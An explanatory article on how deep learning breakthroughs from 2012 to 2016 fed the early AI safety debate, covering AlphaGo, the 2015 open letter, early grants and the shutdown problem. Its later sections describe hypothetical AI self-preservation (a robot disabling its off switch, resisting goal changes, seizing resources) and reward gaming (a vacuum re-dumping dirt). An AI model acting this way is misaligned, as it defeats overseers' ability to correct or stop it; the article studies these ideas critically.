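# Ethical concerns about deep learning in the mid-2010s and their effect on the early AI safety debate

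## What had deep learning achieved by 2016, and why did it unsettle people?

In deep learning, software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It became the leading method in artificial intelligence (AI) after 2012, and between 2014 and early 2017 its progress set off a public argument about where the technology might lead. Philosophers, physicists, entrepreneurs, officials and some computer scientists warned of machines that people could not control, weapons that choose their own targets, unfair decisions that nobody could explain, lost jobs, and power concentrated in a few companies. Many leading researchers thought the more dramatic warnings were misplaced. Two research communities took shape in the same years. AI safety researchers try to make systems do what their designers and users intend, and to prevent accidents and loss of control. AI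 ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, privacy and the social effects of systems in use.

### Learning from examples and from reward

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum to the next layer (many designs replace a negative sum with zero). The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a score for each of a thousand labels. A deep network has many layers in between. In image networks, the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger patterns such as a wheel or a face.

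Programmers choose a network's layers, its training examples and the measure of error, but a training procedure sets the weights, which determine what the network does. The computer starts with random weights, runs an example through the network and measures how far the answer is from the right one. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next example, often millions of times.

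For tasks that have no right answer to copy at each step, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which they train a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores what the system does, such as points in a video game or +1 for a win at chess. Researchers usually train the system to maximize the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that a point now counts for more than the same point later. The reward function doesn't specify how to earn the reward, so the system has to find a way itself.

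### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted such pictures into 1,000 categories. The main measure was the "top-5 error", the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network now called AlexNet. Its error was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

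Neural networks were an old idea that many researchers had written off. The stronger methods of the time relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. On the 2010 version of the test, one of these methods had a top-5 error of 25.7 percent, while AlexNet's was 17.0 percent. AlexNet was still some way from reliable, since it got 37.5 percent of the pictures wrong when allowed only one guess. But it learned its own features during training. It was a "convolutional" network, a type that slides small filters across the whole picture, and engineers did not specify what the 96 filters in its first layer should detect.

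### Atari, 2015

ImageNet still depended on people to label the pictures, but in 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company, described a convolutional network that learned without labels. It learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in February 2015 by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, extended the method to 49 games.

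The network takes in four recent frames of the screen and gives out one number for each action the player could take. That number, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the program takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Correct estimates would satisfy, on average, the equation

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. At first the two sides disagree wildly. Training shrinks the gap. With γ at 0.99, a point a hundred decisions away counts for about 37 percent of a point now. The program started out choosing its actions at random, and over the first million frames it shifted to its own best estimate nine times in ten.

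Earlier attempts to combine this rule with neural networks had often failed, partly because successive frames are so similar and partly because every adjustment to the weights also changes the target, the right-hand side of the equation. Mnih and colleagues had the program store its last million frames and learn from random samples of them. They also held the target fixed for a while before updating it.

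The program beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. The researchers also compared it with a professional games tester, using a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100. The program scored above 75 on 29 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and clear the bricks from the back. Dharshan Kumaran and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, singled out this manoeuvre as surprisingly far-sighted when they presented the work to the public (Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*).

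The term "human-level" needs qualifying, because the program had the equivalent of 38 days of practice on each game, while the tester had about two hours. The researchers also trained a new network for every game, so the one that mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The program did worst relative to the tester on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long run of correct moves before the player scores any points. In March 2020, Google DeepMind (2020) still listed that game among four on which agents of this kind had consistently failed to score.

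### Go, 2016

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play in Go and 10¹²⁴ in chess. Chess programs search ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula that experts helped write. Nobody had managed to write a good enough formula for Go.

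DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to judge moves and positions from data. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was trained. A "policy network" first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions on an internet Go server. On positions it had not seen before, it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time, while other groups had reached 44.4 percent. The network then played against earlier versions of itself with a simple reward function that gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. After this self-play, it won more than 80 percent of its games against the version trained only to imitate people. A second "value network" learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

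During a real game, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. It used the policy network to choose which moves to explore, and the value network, together with quick simulated games played to the end, to evaluate the resulting positions. Surprisingly, the version of the policy network trained to imitate human players worked better in this role than the stronger, self-taught version. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a wider spread of promising moves. AlphaGo examined only some 60,000 positions a second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

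In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best player of the last decade and reported that AlphaGo won four games to one. The second game became famous for AlphaGo's 37th move. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes it as the apparent turning point and a move that "would never be played by a human player". Lee won the fourth game with a brilliant 78th move, to which AlphaGo replied with a mistake. In the fifth, according to Hassabis, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like an error but could have been a creative and effective new idea.

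Experts had expected computers to take longer to master Go, though they left fewer forecasts on record than later accounts suggest. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who had worked on a leading Go program, rated the best programs on the full board as strong amateurs in *Go-bot, go*. They noted that progress had slowed and thought machines would "eventually" match the grand masters, but gave no date. The same year Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, guessed that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years off, and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo won about eight years sooner than he had guessed.

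The stronger statements about how early the victory came are mostly from the winning side. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a victory "at least a decade away", and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still puts it a decade before many experts thought possible. *Go, Go AlphaGo*, an article in Discover magazine, went further and reported that experts had called even 2030 a stretch, which is well beyond anything Coulom or Schaeffer's group said. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also guessed about ten years, which turned out to be fairly accurate.

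### What people found worrying

Google DeepMind (2016) was proud that its agents learned from raw inputs "without any hand-engineered features", but the same fact made other people uneasy. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line, whereas a deep network's behavior depends on a mass of weights, few of which mean anything individually. Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs that someone thought to test, and researchers already knew that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. Concern also came from within the field. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, a former president, treated guaranteeing that learned systems behave properly as an open technical challenge (*Rise of Concerns about AI*, 2015).

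In reinforcement learning, the designers of the Atari player and AlphaGo specified a score, and the programs learned how to raise it. The tunnel in Breakout and the 37th move were welcome surprises because everybody wanted a higher score. People naturally wondered what the same process would produce where the score matched their wishes less well, or where a program could act outside a game. Even for Atari, Mnih and colleagues had to alter the score. To use the same training settings for every game, they capped each gain at +1 and each loss at −1 during training, and they acknowledged that a network trained this way could not tell a large reward from a small one.

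The breadth of the method also unsettled people. Schaeffer and colleagues had described the strong game programs of the past as "idiot savants", each good at one game and useless at the rest, and had reported no truly successful use of machine learning for general game playing. They were referring to a contest in which programs receive the written rules of an unfamiliar game, which differs from the Atari study that *Nature* published seven months later. By 2016 convolutional networks had handled photographs, Atari screens and Go boards, and to some observers this looked like a path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. The evidence for that was weaker than it looked, because researchers could reuse the general method on a new task, but the knowledge in a trained network did not transfer. The Atari researchers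 had picked their settings by trying them on five of the games. AlphaGo also needed a search procedure and some inputs specific to Go, although its accuracy in predicting expert moves fell only from 57.0 to 55.7 percent when it used just the board and the move history.

If specialists in Go could misjudge their own subject by most of a decade, then the surveys in which experts put AGI decades away deserved wide margins of error. AGI could still arrive later than the experts predicted, as well as sooner, and Go is an unusually favourable case for AI, with fixed rules, an exact score and unlimited practice at no risk. Money and hardware mattered too. The larger version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and a forecaster in 2014 might have judged the difficulty correctly but underestimated how much a company would spend on it.

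### Earlier warnings

The fear was much older than deep learning. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, cautioned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AAAI held a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008–09. None of this moved many working researchers, probably because it concerned a kind of machine that nobody knew how to begin building, while their own programs each did one narrow task. Even in October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz saw "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. They added that no one had formally studied the intelligence explosion, and that it conflicted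 with what computer scientists understood about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. They also noted that most of the prominent people raising the alarm came from outside computer science. Still, they wanted the field to study loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far off.

### Main events, 2014 to January 2017

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- May 2014: Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek publish a warning about AI in *The Independent*.
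- May 2014: Governments hold their first United Nations meeting on lethal autonomous weapons.
- July 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference and publishes the open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence".
- February 2015: *Nature* publishes the Atari study.
- July 2015: AI and robotics researchers publish an open letter on autonomous weapons.
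- December 2015: The founders of OpenAI announce the new laboratory.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- April 2016: The European Union adopts the General Data Protection Regulation.
- May 2016: ProPublica publishes "Machine Bias".
- June 2016: Researchers at Google and elsewhere release "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- September 2016: Large technology companies announce the Partnership on AI.
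- October 2016: The White House publishes "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence".
- January 2017: The Future of Life Institute holds its Asilomar conference, which produces the Asilomar AI Principles.

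## How did fear of uncontrollable AI reach machine learning researchers?

Most of the warnings about AI that reached newspapers in 2014 came from people who did not build learning systems. An early one was *Stephen Hawking*, a May 2014 article in The Independent by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Prompted by the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine intelligence, they argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They expected autonomous weapons first and economic upheaval later, and further ahead they saw the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. They wrote that whether anyone could control AI would then matter more than who controlled it.

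The four complained that hardly anyone studied these problems seriously outside a few non-profit institutes. They named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the new Future of Life Institute in Boston. They weren't neutral, because Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board (University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014) and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

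In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence*. The book asked how people could keep control of a superintelligence, which he defined as a system far better than the best people in almost every intellectual field. He considered limiting what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and shaping its goals, and he found serious weaknesses in both approaches. His argument that a capable machine would resist shutdown later became a separate research topic. The book was demanding and came from a university press, but it became a bestseller. Academics took notice too, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it at length in the journal *Futures*.

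Its most influential reader was Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had invested in DeepMind. In August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked him about AI. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he replied that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He also suggested that governments might need to oversee it. In the remark that newspapers repeated most, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, he compared AI developers to people who summon a demon and feel sure they can control it. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

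Many machine learning researchers found Musk's demon comparison ridiculous. Their programs had only recently become good at recognising speech and objects, and this work seemed nowhere near what he described. But the public impression remained. In December 2014, several researchers discussed it at the banquet of NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main conference on neural networks and related methods. They wondered how the publicity would affect their research. They disagreed about which issues deserved priority but agreed that they should join the debate, because their methods had set off the fears and others would speak for them if they stayed out.

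This was a defensive reason to take part, and it didn't require anybody to believe in superintelligence.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which ran on volunteers and was less than a year old, brought some of these researchers together with the people who had been raising the alarm. Its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the money came from the institute and from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded the institute and CSER.

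The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would pass on a participant's statements without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), they wanted people to speak candidly. An employee of Google could hardly discuss the dangers of the company's products in front of reporters who had spent the autumn covering comparisons of AI to demons.

More than 70 people attended. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) cover all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Dietterich also attended, as did Tom Mitchell, a former president of the AAAI. At least eleven participants worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel. Other participants included economists who came to discuss jobs, lawyers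 who came to discuss liability, and Heather Roff, who worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons. Bostrom and Musk came too, as did researchers from MIRI and the Oxford institute who already worked on superintelligence full time. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom spoke about the next steps in that work and that Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, presented his estimates of how many jobs computers might take over.

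The three best-known figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, are not listed among the participants, but all three signed the open letter that followed.

### The open letter

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Oxford institute, drafted the letter. Its full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories say that AI is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They recommend more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They don't ask for regulation or a slowdown, and they don't mention extinction or superintelligence.

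Russell and Tegmark had helped write the article in The Independent eight months earlier, and they reused part of it in the letter. Both texts say that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, then describe what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence. The article went on to warn that the creation of AI might be the last event in history, while the letter recommended research on how to enjoy the benefits and avoid "potential pitfalls". The letter also dropped the end of war from the list of hoped-for benefits, leaving only the end of disease and poverty.

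The milder wording allowed people who thought fears of superintelligence were exaggerated to sign, including LeCun, who headed AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. It also made a signature weak evidence of what the signer believed, since both researchers who cared only about reliable self-driving cars and those who feared the end of humanity could sign.

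By 11 January the letter had over 70 signatures, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). When *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, reprinted it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000, and the Future of Life Institute's counter now stands at 11,251. The later totals are weak evidence of opinion within the profession, because anyone could sign, and filmmakers, artists and health-care workers did. The top of the list is more informative, beginning with Russell, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz and continuing with heads of laboratories and professors of computer science. Musk comes 37th. According to the magazine, the names appear in the order people signed, although they are grouped so neatly by profession that somebody may have arranged them.

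Journalists did not always distinguish the letter from the longer paper attached to it. In *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), the news agency AFP said the letter raised concerns about indiscriminate weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control, but those topics are in the paper.

### Four ways for a system to fail

The attached paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), was a research agenda later published in *AI Magazine*. It divides the problem of building reliable AI into verification, validity, security and control, according to how a system can go wrong.

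Verification means proving that a system satisfies a formal requirement, or in the authors' words, "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already done this for some ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof against crashes and unsafe operations. Such a proof is harder for a robot, because its designers know only part of the environment it will work in. It is harder again for a system that learns. The theory of learning does offer guarantees of a kind: with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained system will make errors on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided they come from the same source as the training examples. In the simplest textbook case, the learner chooses among N possible rules, one of which is perfect, and the guarantee holds once the number of examples reaches

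m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

AlexNet has about 60 million weights. If a computer stores each one in 32 bits, N, the number of possible networks, is 2 to the power of 1.92 billion. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 percent would then take roughly 130 billion labelled pictures, and AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million. Tests showed that it worked far better than the formula guaranteed, but Russell and colleagues wanted assurance for untested cases.

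Validity concerns the requirement itself: "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The assumptions may be false. For example, a proof that a car will always stop in time does not apply on an icy road if it assumes a dry one. The system may also meet the requirement exactly and still do something nobody wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. Each repetition raises its score but leaves the floor no cleaner. The designers should have scored the cleanliness of the floor. A proof could not have revealed the mistake, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check the requirement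 against.

Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicts that AI will become both a target of cyberattacks and a tool for carrying them out. Control covers what people can do after the other precautions have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The paper's example is a car that drives itself most of the time and has to hand over to a person safely, which means recognising when a handover is needed.

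These categories gave engineers a way to work on a concern that philosophers had raised. A researcher could start studying validity with a vacuum cleaner, without having a view on superintelligence. The same four headings covered both familiar and distant problems, so the distant ones could be presented as harder versions of the familiar ones.

### Near and distant priorities

Much of the near-term agenda in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" concerns economics, law and ethics rather than computer science. Its economic questions include which jobs machines would take over and in what order, whether the gains would go to a few people, and which policies might help, from retraining to a basic income. One legal concern is that manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits even if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States.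 The questions about autonomous weapons include whether they could comply with the laws of war, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban it, and how to keep a human responsible for each weapon. The agenda also covers how people's right to privacy should limit systems that interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails.

The long-term agenda concerns systems that learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues did not predict when such systems would arrive and conceded that researchers disagreed widely about the odds. They argued that few would confidently call the chance negligible, and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They concluded that a modest investment in safety research was reasonable,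 just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. The comparison is imperfect because an insurance policy pays out after a fire, whereas nobody could know whether safety research done in 2015 would help with machines of an unknown design decades later.

Several of the long-term topics are now established research areas, some under other names.

| Topic in the 2015 paper | What the authors had in mind | Usual name today |
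|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the reward signal | A capable system takes control of its score instead of doing the task | Reward hacking, reward tampering |
| Learning values while running | A system infers what people want by watching what they do | Value learning, reward modelling |
| Learned concepts in radically new situations | A concept that works in training may fail elsewhere | Distributional shift, goal misgeneralisation |
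| Systems that do not avoid shutdown or changes | Designers build the system so that it has no reason to resist | Corrigibility |
| Containers for systems that may misbehave | Engineers design the system and its container together and watch for anomalies | Sandboxing, AI control |
| Secure test beds | Researchers test systems at different levels of ability | Safety evaluations |

Other items have aged less well, or at least remain further from practice. One concerned machines that rewrite themselves. To trust its successor, such a machine would ideally prove that the successor reasons correctly. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot straightforwardly certify a successor that reasons the way it does. It was unclear whether anyone could get round this.

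The agenda also has omissions that are easier to see now. It has no heading for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, or for unfair decisions by learned systems. It mentions race, class and gender only in connection with automation's effects on income. It also contains little about neural networks, although, as Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged a few weeks after the conference, deep learning was a main reason the subject suddenly seemed pressing.

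### Musk's money and the first grants

On 15 January 2015, days after the letter appeared, the Future of Life Institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI. Musk cited the researchers' agreement as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He had been convinced of the danger since at least the previous August, so the letter probably did not change his mind, but it did give him respectable people to fund.

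Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute chose 37 of them to share about 7 million dollars over up to three years, or roughly 190,000 dollars per team, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). The largest grant, 1.5 million dollars according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy.

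The projects were as broad as the agenda. Three teams worked on systems that learn what people prefer by observing them. At Carnegie Mellon University, Manuela Veloso planned to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Dietterich proposed a way for a learning system to detect situations its designers had not anticipated. Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, and Roff studied human control of weapons. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to work directly on superintelligent systems. The announcement coincided with the release of a new *Terminator* film, and Tegmark said that killer robots in films distracted people from the real issues.

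Musk's donation covered 6 million dollars of this round. The other 1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that saw the competition as the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Its staff had concluded that there were more good proposals than money to fund them. Dario Amodei, one of the advisers who helped them assess the applications, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the next year and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

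Open Philanthropy openly acknowledged the shortcomings. The organisers had told finalists that requests under 100,000 dollars had a better chance, and they capped university overheads at 15 percent. Some applicants doubted that so little money was worth the paperwork, and several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The first large sum for AI safety therefore funded relatively little research on deep learning, the method that had caused the alarm. Open Philanthropy also expected that some projects would have found money elsewhere, and thought the main risk was that the research would prove useless.

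### From NIPS to new institutes

In December 2015 the subject entered the official programme of the NIPS conference, where attendance had almost doubled in a year to nearly 4,000. The organising committee had revived an old format, the half-day symposium, so that large topics such as deep learning would not swamp the main programme. One of the three proposals it accepted was *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), on the effects of machine learning on society. Its organisers, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, had all been in Puerto Rico. They gave their colleagues the same argument that had been made at the banquet a year earlier: the field had to engage with public discussion "so as not to become the victim of it", as they said genetic engineering had.

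The symposium, held on the afternoon and evening of 10 December, had panels on near-term effects, the timing of general AI and research priorities. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015), written by a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who helped organise the symposium, describes lively disagreement. Andrew Ng of Baidu, a leading sceptic, mocked worries about general AI but agreed that somebody should work on long-term safety. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought the danger was less imminent than the media suggested, but that the research problems deserved more effort. He recommended work on keeping a system's goals stable, interrupting it safely and containing it.

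The panellists also argued about interpretability, which the January agenda had left out. LeCun doubted it was worth any loss of performance. Percy Liang of Stanford replied that researchers would increasingly have to explain their systems to the rest of the world, and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clear definition before anyone drew conclusions. Despite his scepticism, LeCun had already proposed a further meeting on the future of AI, which took place in New York in January 2016. OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory the same week as the symposium.

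Permanent institutes followed in 2016. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in October with a grant of 10 million pounds from the Leverhulme Trust. Its director, Huw Price, was a philosopher who had co-founded CSER and attended the Puerto Rico conference. The two centres gave the subject posts and students at major universities, which three-year grants could not. The network was small, and many of the same people were speakers, signatories, grant winners and directors.

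### Explaining the change

Fame alone had not won researchers over. Hawking and Musk were as well known in October 2014 as in January 2015, but their earlier warnings had mostly irritated the researchers whose work they described. Their names did help publicise the letter. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired* among the outlets that covered it, and the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) mentions Hawking and Musk as fellow signatories of two of the university's professors. But Dietterich and Horvitz probably mattered more to researchers deciding whether the topic was respectable, since a young scientist's career depends on people like them.

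The grants cannot explain why people signed the letter, because the leading researchers had signed before Musk's donation became public. The money mattered later, when it turned a general endorsement into proposals and 300 teams had to work out what they would do. The letter's careful wording seems to be the best explanation for the signatures, although the researchers it persuaded already had reasons to get involved, including rapid progress in their field and fear of a public backlash.

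Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark and thinks AI researchers succeeded partly because they acted early, before others set the terms of the debate. They also had recognised expertise and good access to companies and governments. Belfield worked at CSER and was an associate of the Leverhulme Centre, so he was assessing a movement he belonged to. His explanation fits the events, but he did not test it against a case where researchers acted later or less cautiously.

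Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found that AI safety research had increased significantly since 2015. Their broad definition of the field included fairness, privacy and ethics, and most of the growth came from interpretability research. Work on AI ethics had been increasing since 2003 and grew rapidly from around 2010, well before the letter.

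Juric and colleagues' count cannot show that the events of 2015 caused the increase, because machine learning as a whole was growing very quickly and they did not measure safety papers as a share of it. Their searches also included a lot of ordinary engineering work. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms were among the common keywords. The searches also missed work that appeared only on blogs or that MIRI kept private. In 2019 there was still comparatively little research on the topics closest to the fears of 2014, which were how to interrupt a system and how to stop it from gaming its reward.

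## Why might a capable machine resist being switched off?

The argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off assumes only that the machine pursues some goal and will make more progress toward it while running. The machine need not fear death or have a wicked goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto, set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public six years later. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers in Berkeley, Oxford and London turned it into mathematical problems they could try to solve.

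### Harmless goals, harmful means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro warned that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm unless its designers take care. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless they are explicitly counteracted. He expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a chess robot. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

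Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that a few instrumental goals, those an agent pursues as a means to something else, are useful for almost any final goal. The argument below also includes Omohundro's point about resources.

1. The machine has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the machine is still running later, it can usually do more to achieve that goal, so it has a reason to stay on.
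3. If somebody changes its goal, the machine will work towards something else from then on. By the standard of its present goal that is a loss, so it has a reason to keep the goal unchanged.
4. Computing power, money and materials help with most tasks, so it has a reason to collect them.
5. A more intelligent machine is more likely to recognise these reasons and act on them.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it disables the switch, which carries a 1 percent risk of spilling the coffee, it succeeds with probability 0.99. A robot that picks the plan with the best chance of success will disable the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

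Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, he noted, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also argued that greater intelligence would not lead a machine to better goals, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). Even if a machine understood that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal, it would still have a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, because it would judge the correction by the goal it already has.

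### Weak points in the argument

The argument starts from the assumption that the machine compares plans by their effect on a lasting goal. Many programs don't work like that, and some that do can consider only a narrow set of plans. AlphaGo chose its moves by their expected effect on the result, but it could choose only among moves on the board, none of which could affect its power supply.

Staying on may also do little to advance a machine's goal. Bostrom observed that a program able to make exact copies of itself might have little reason to preserve any one of them, and he considered preserving goals more fundamental for software than survival. A machine might still change its goal so that others would trust its promises, because other agents care what its goals are, or because it has a final goal about what kind of agent to be. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if storing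 that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

Another weakness of the argument is that other reasons can outweigh a machine's reason to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have many final goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on could serve one goal and conflict with another, so we can't tell what the machine will do until someone specifies its goals and their weights. He adds that to support fears of human extinction, the argument must also show that machines would resist shutdown even when staying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many goals.

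The claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to resist being switched off is also open to dispute. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that these agents lean towards preserving their desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance. But this bias is weaker than a near-universal tendency, and developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems on particular tasks and try to make them cooperative, with varying success.

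### Corrigibility

On 18 October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on a problem that its researchers called corrigibility. They presented the report at an AAAI workshop in Austin the following January, and Russell and colleagues included the topic in their research agenda.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not manipulate or deceive them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report the fault, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. They rejected adding penalties for deception and for blocking the off switch, because a machine with a reason to deceive would look for forms of deception that the penalty did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to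 fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

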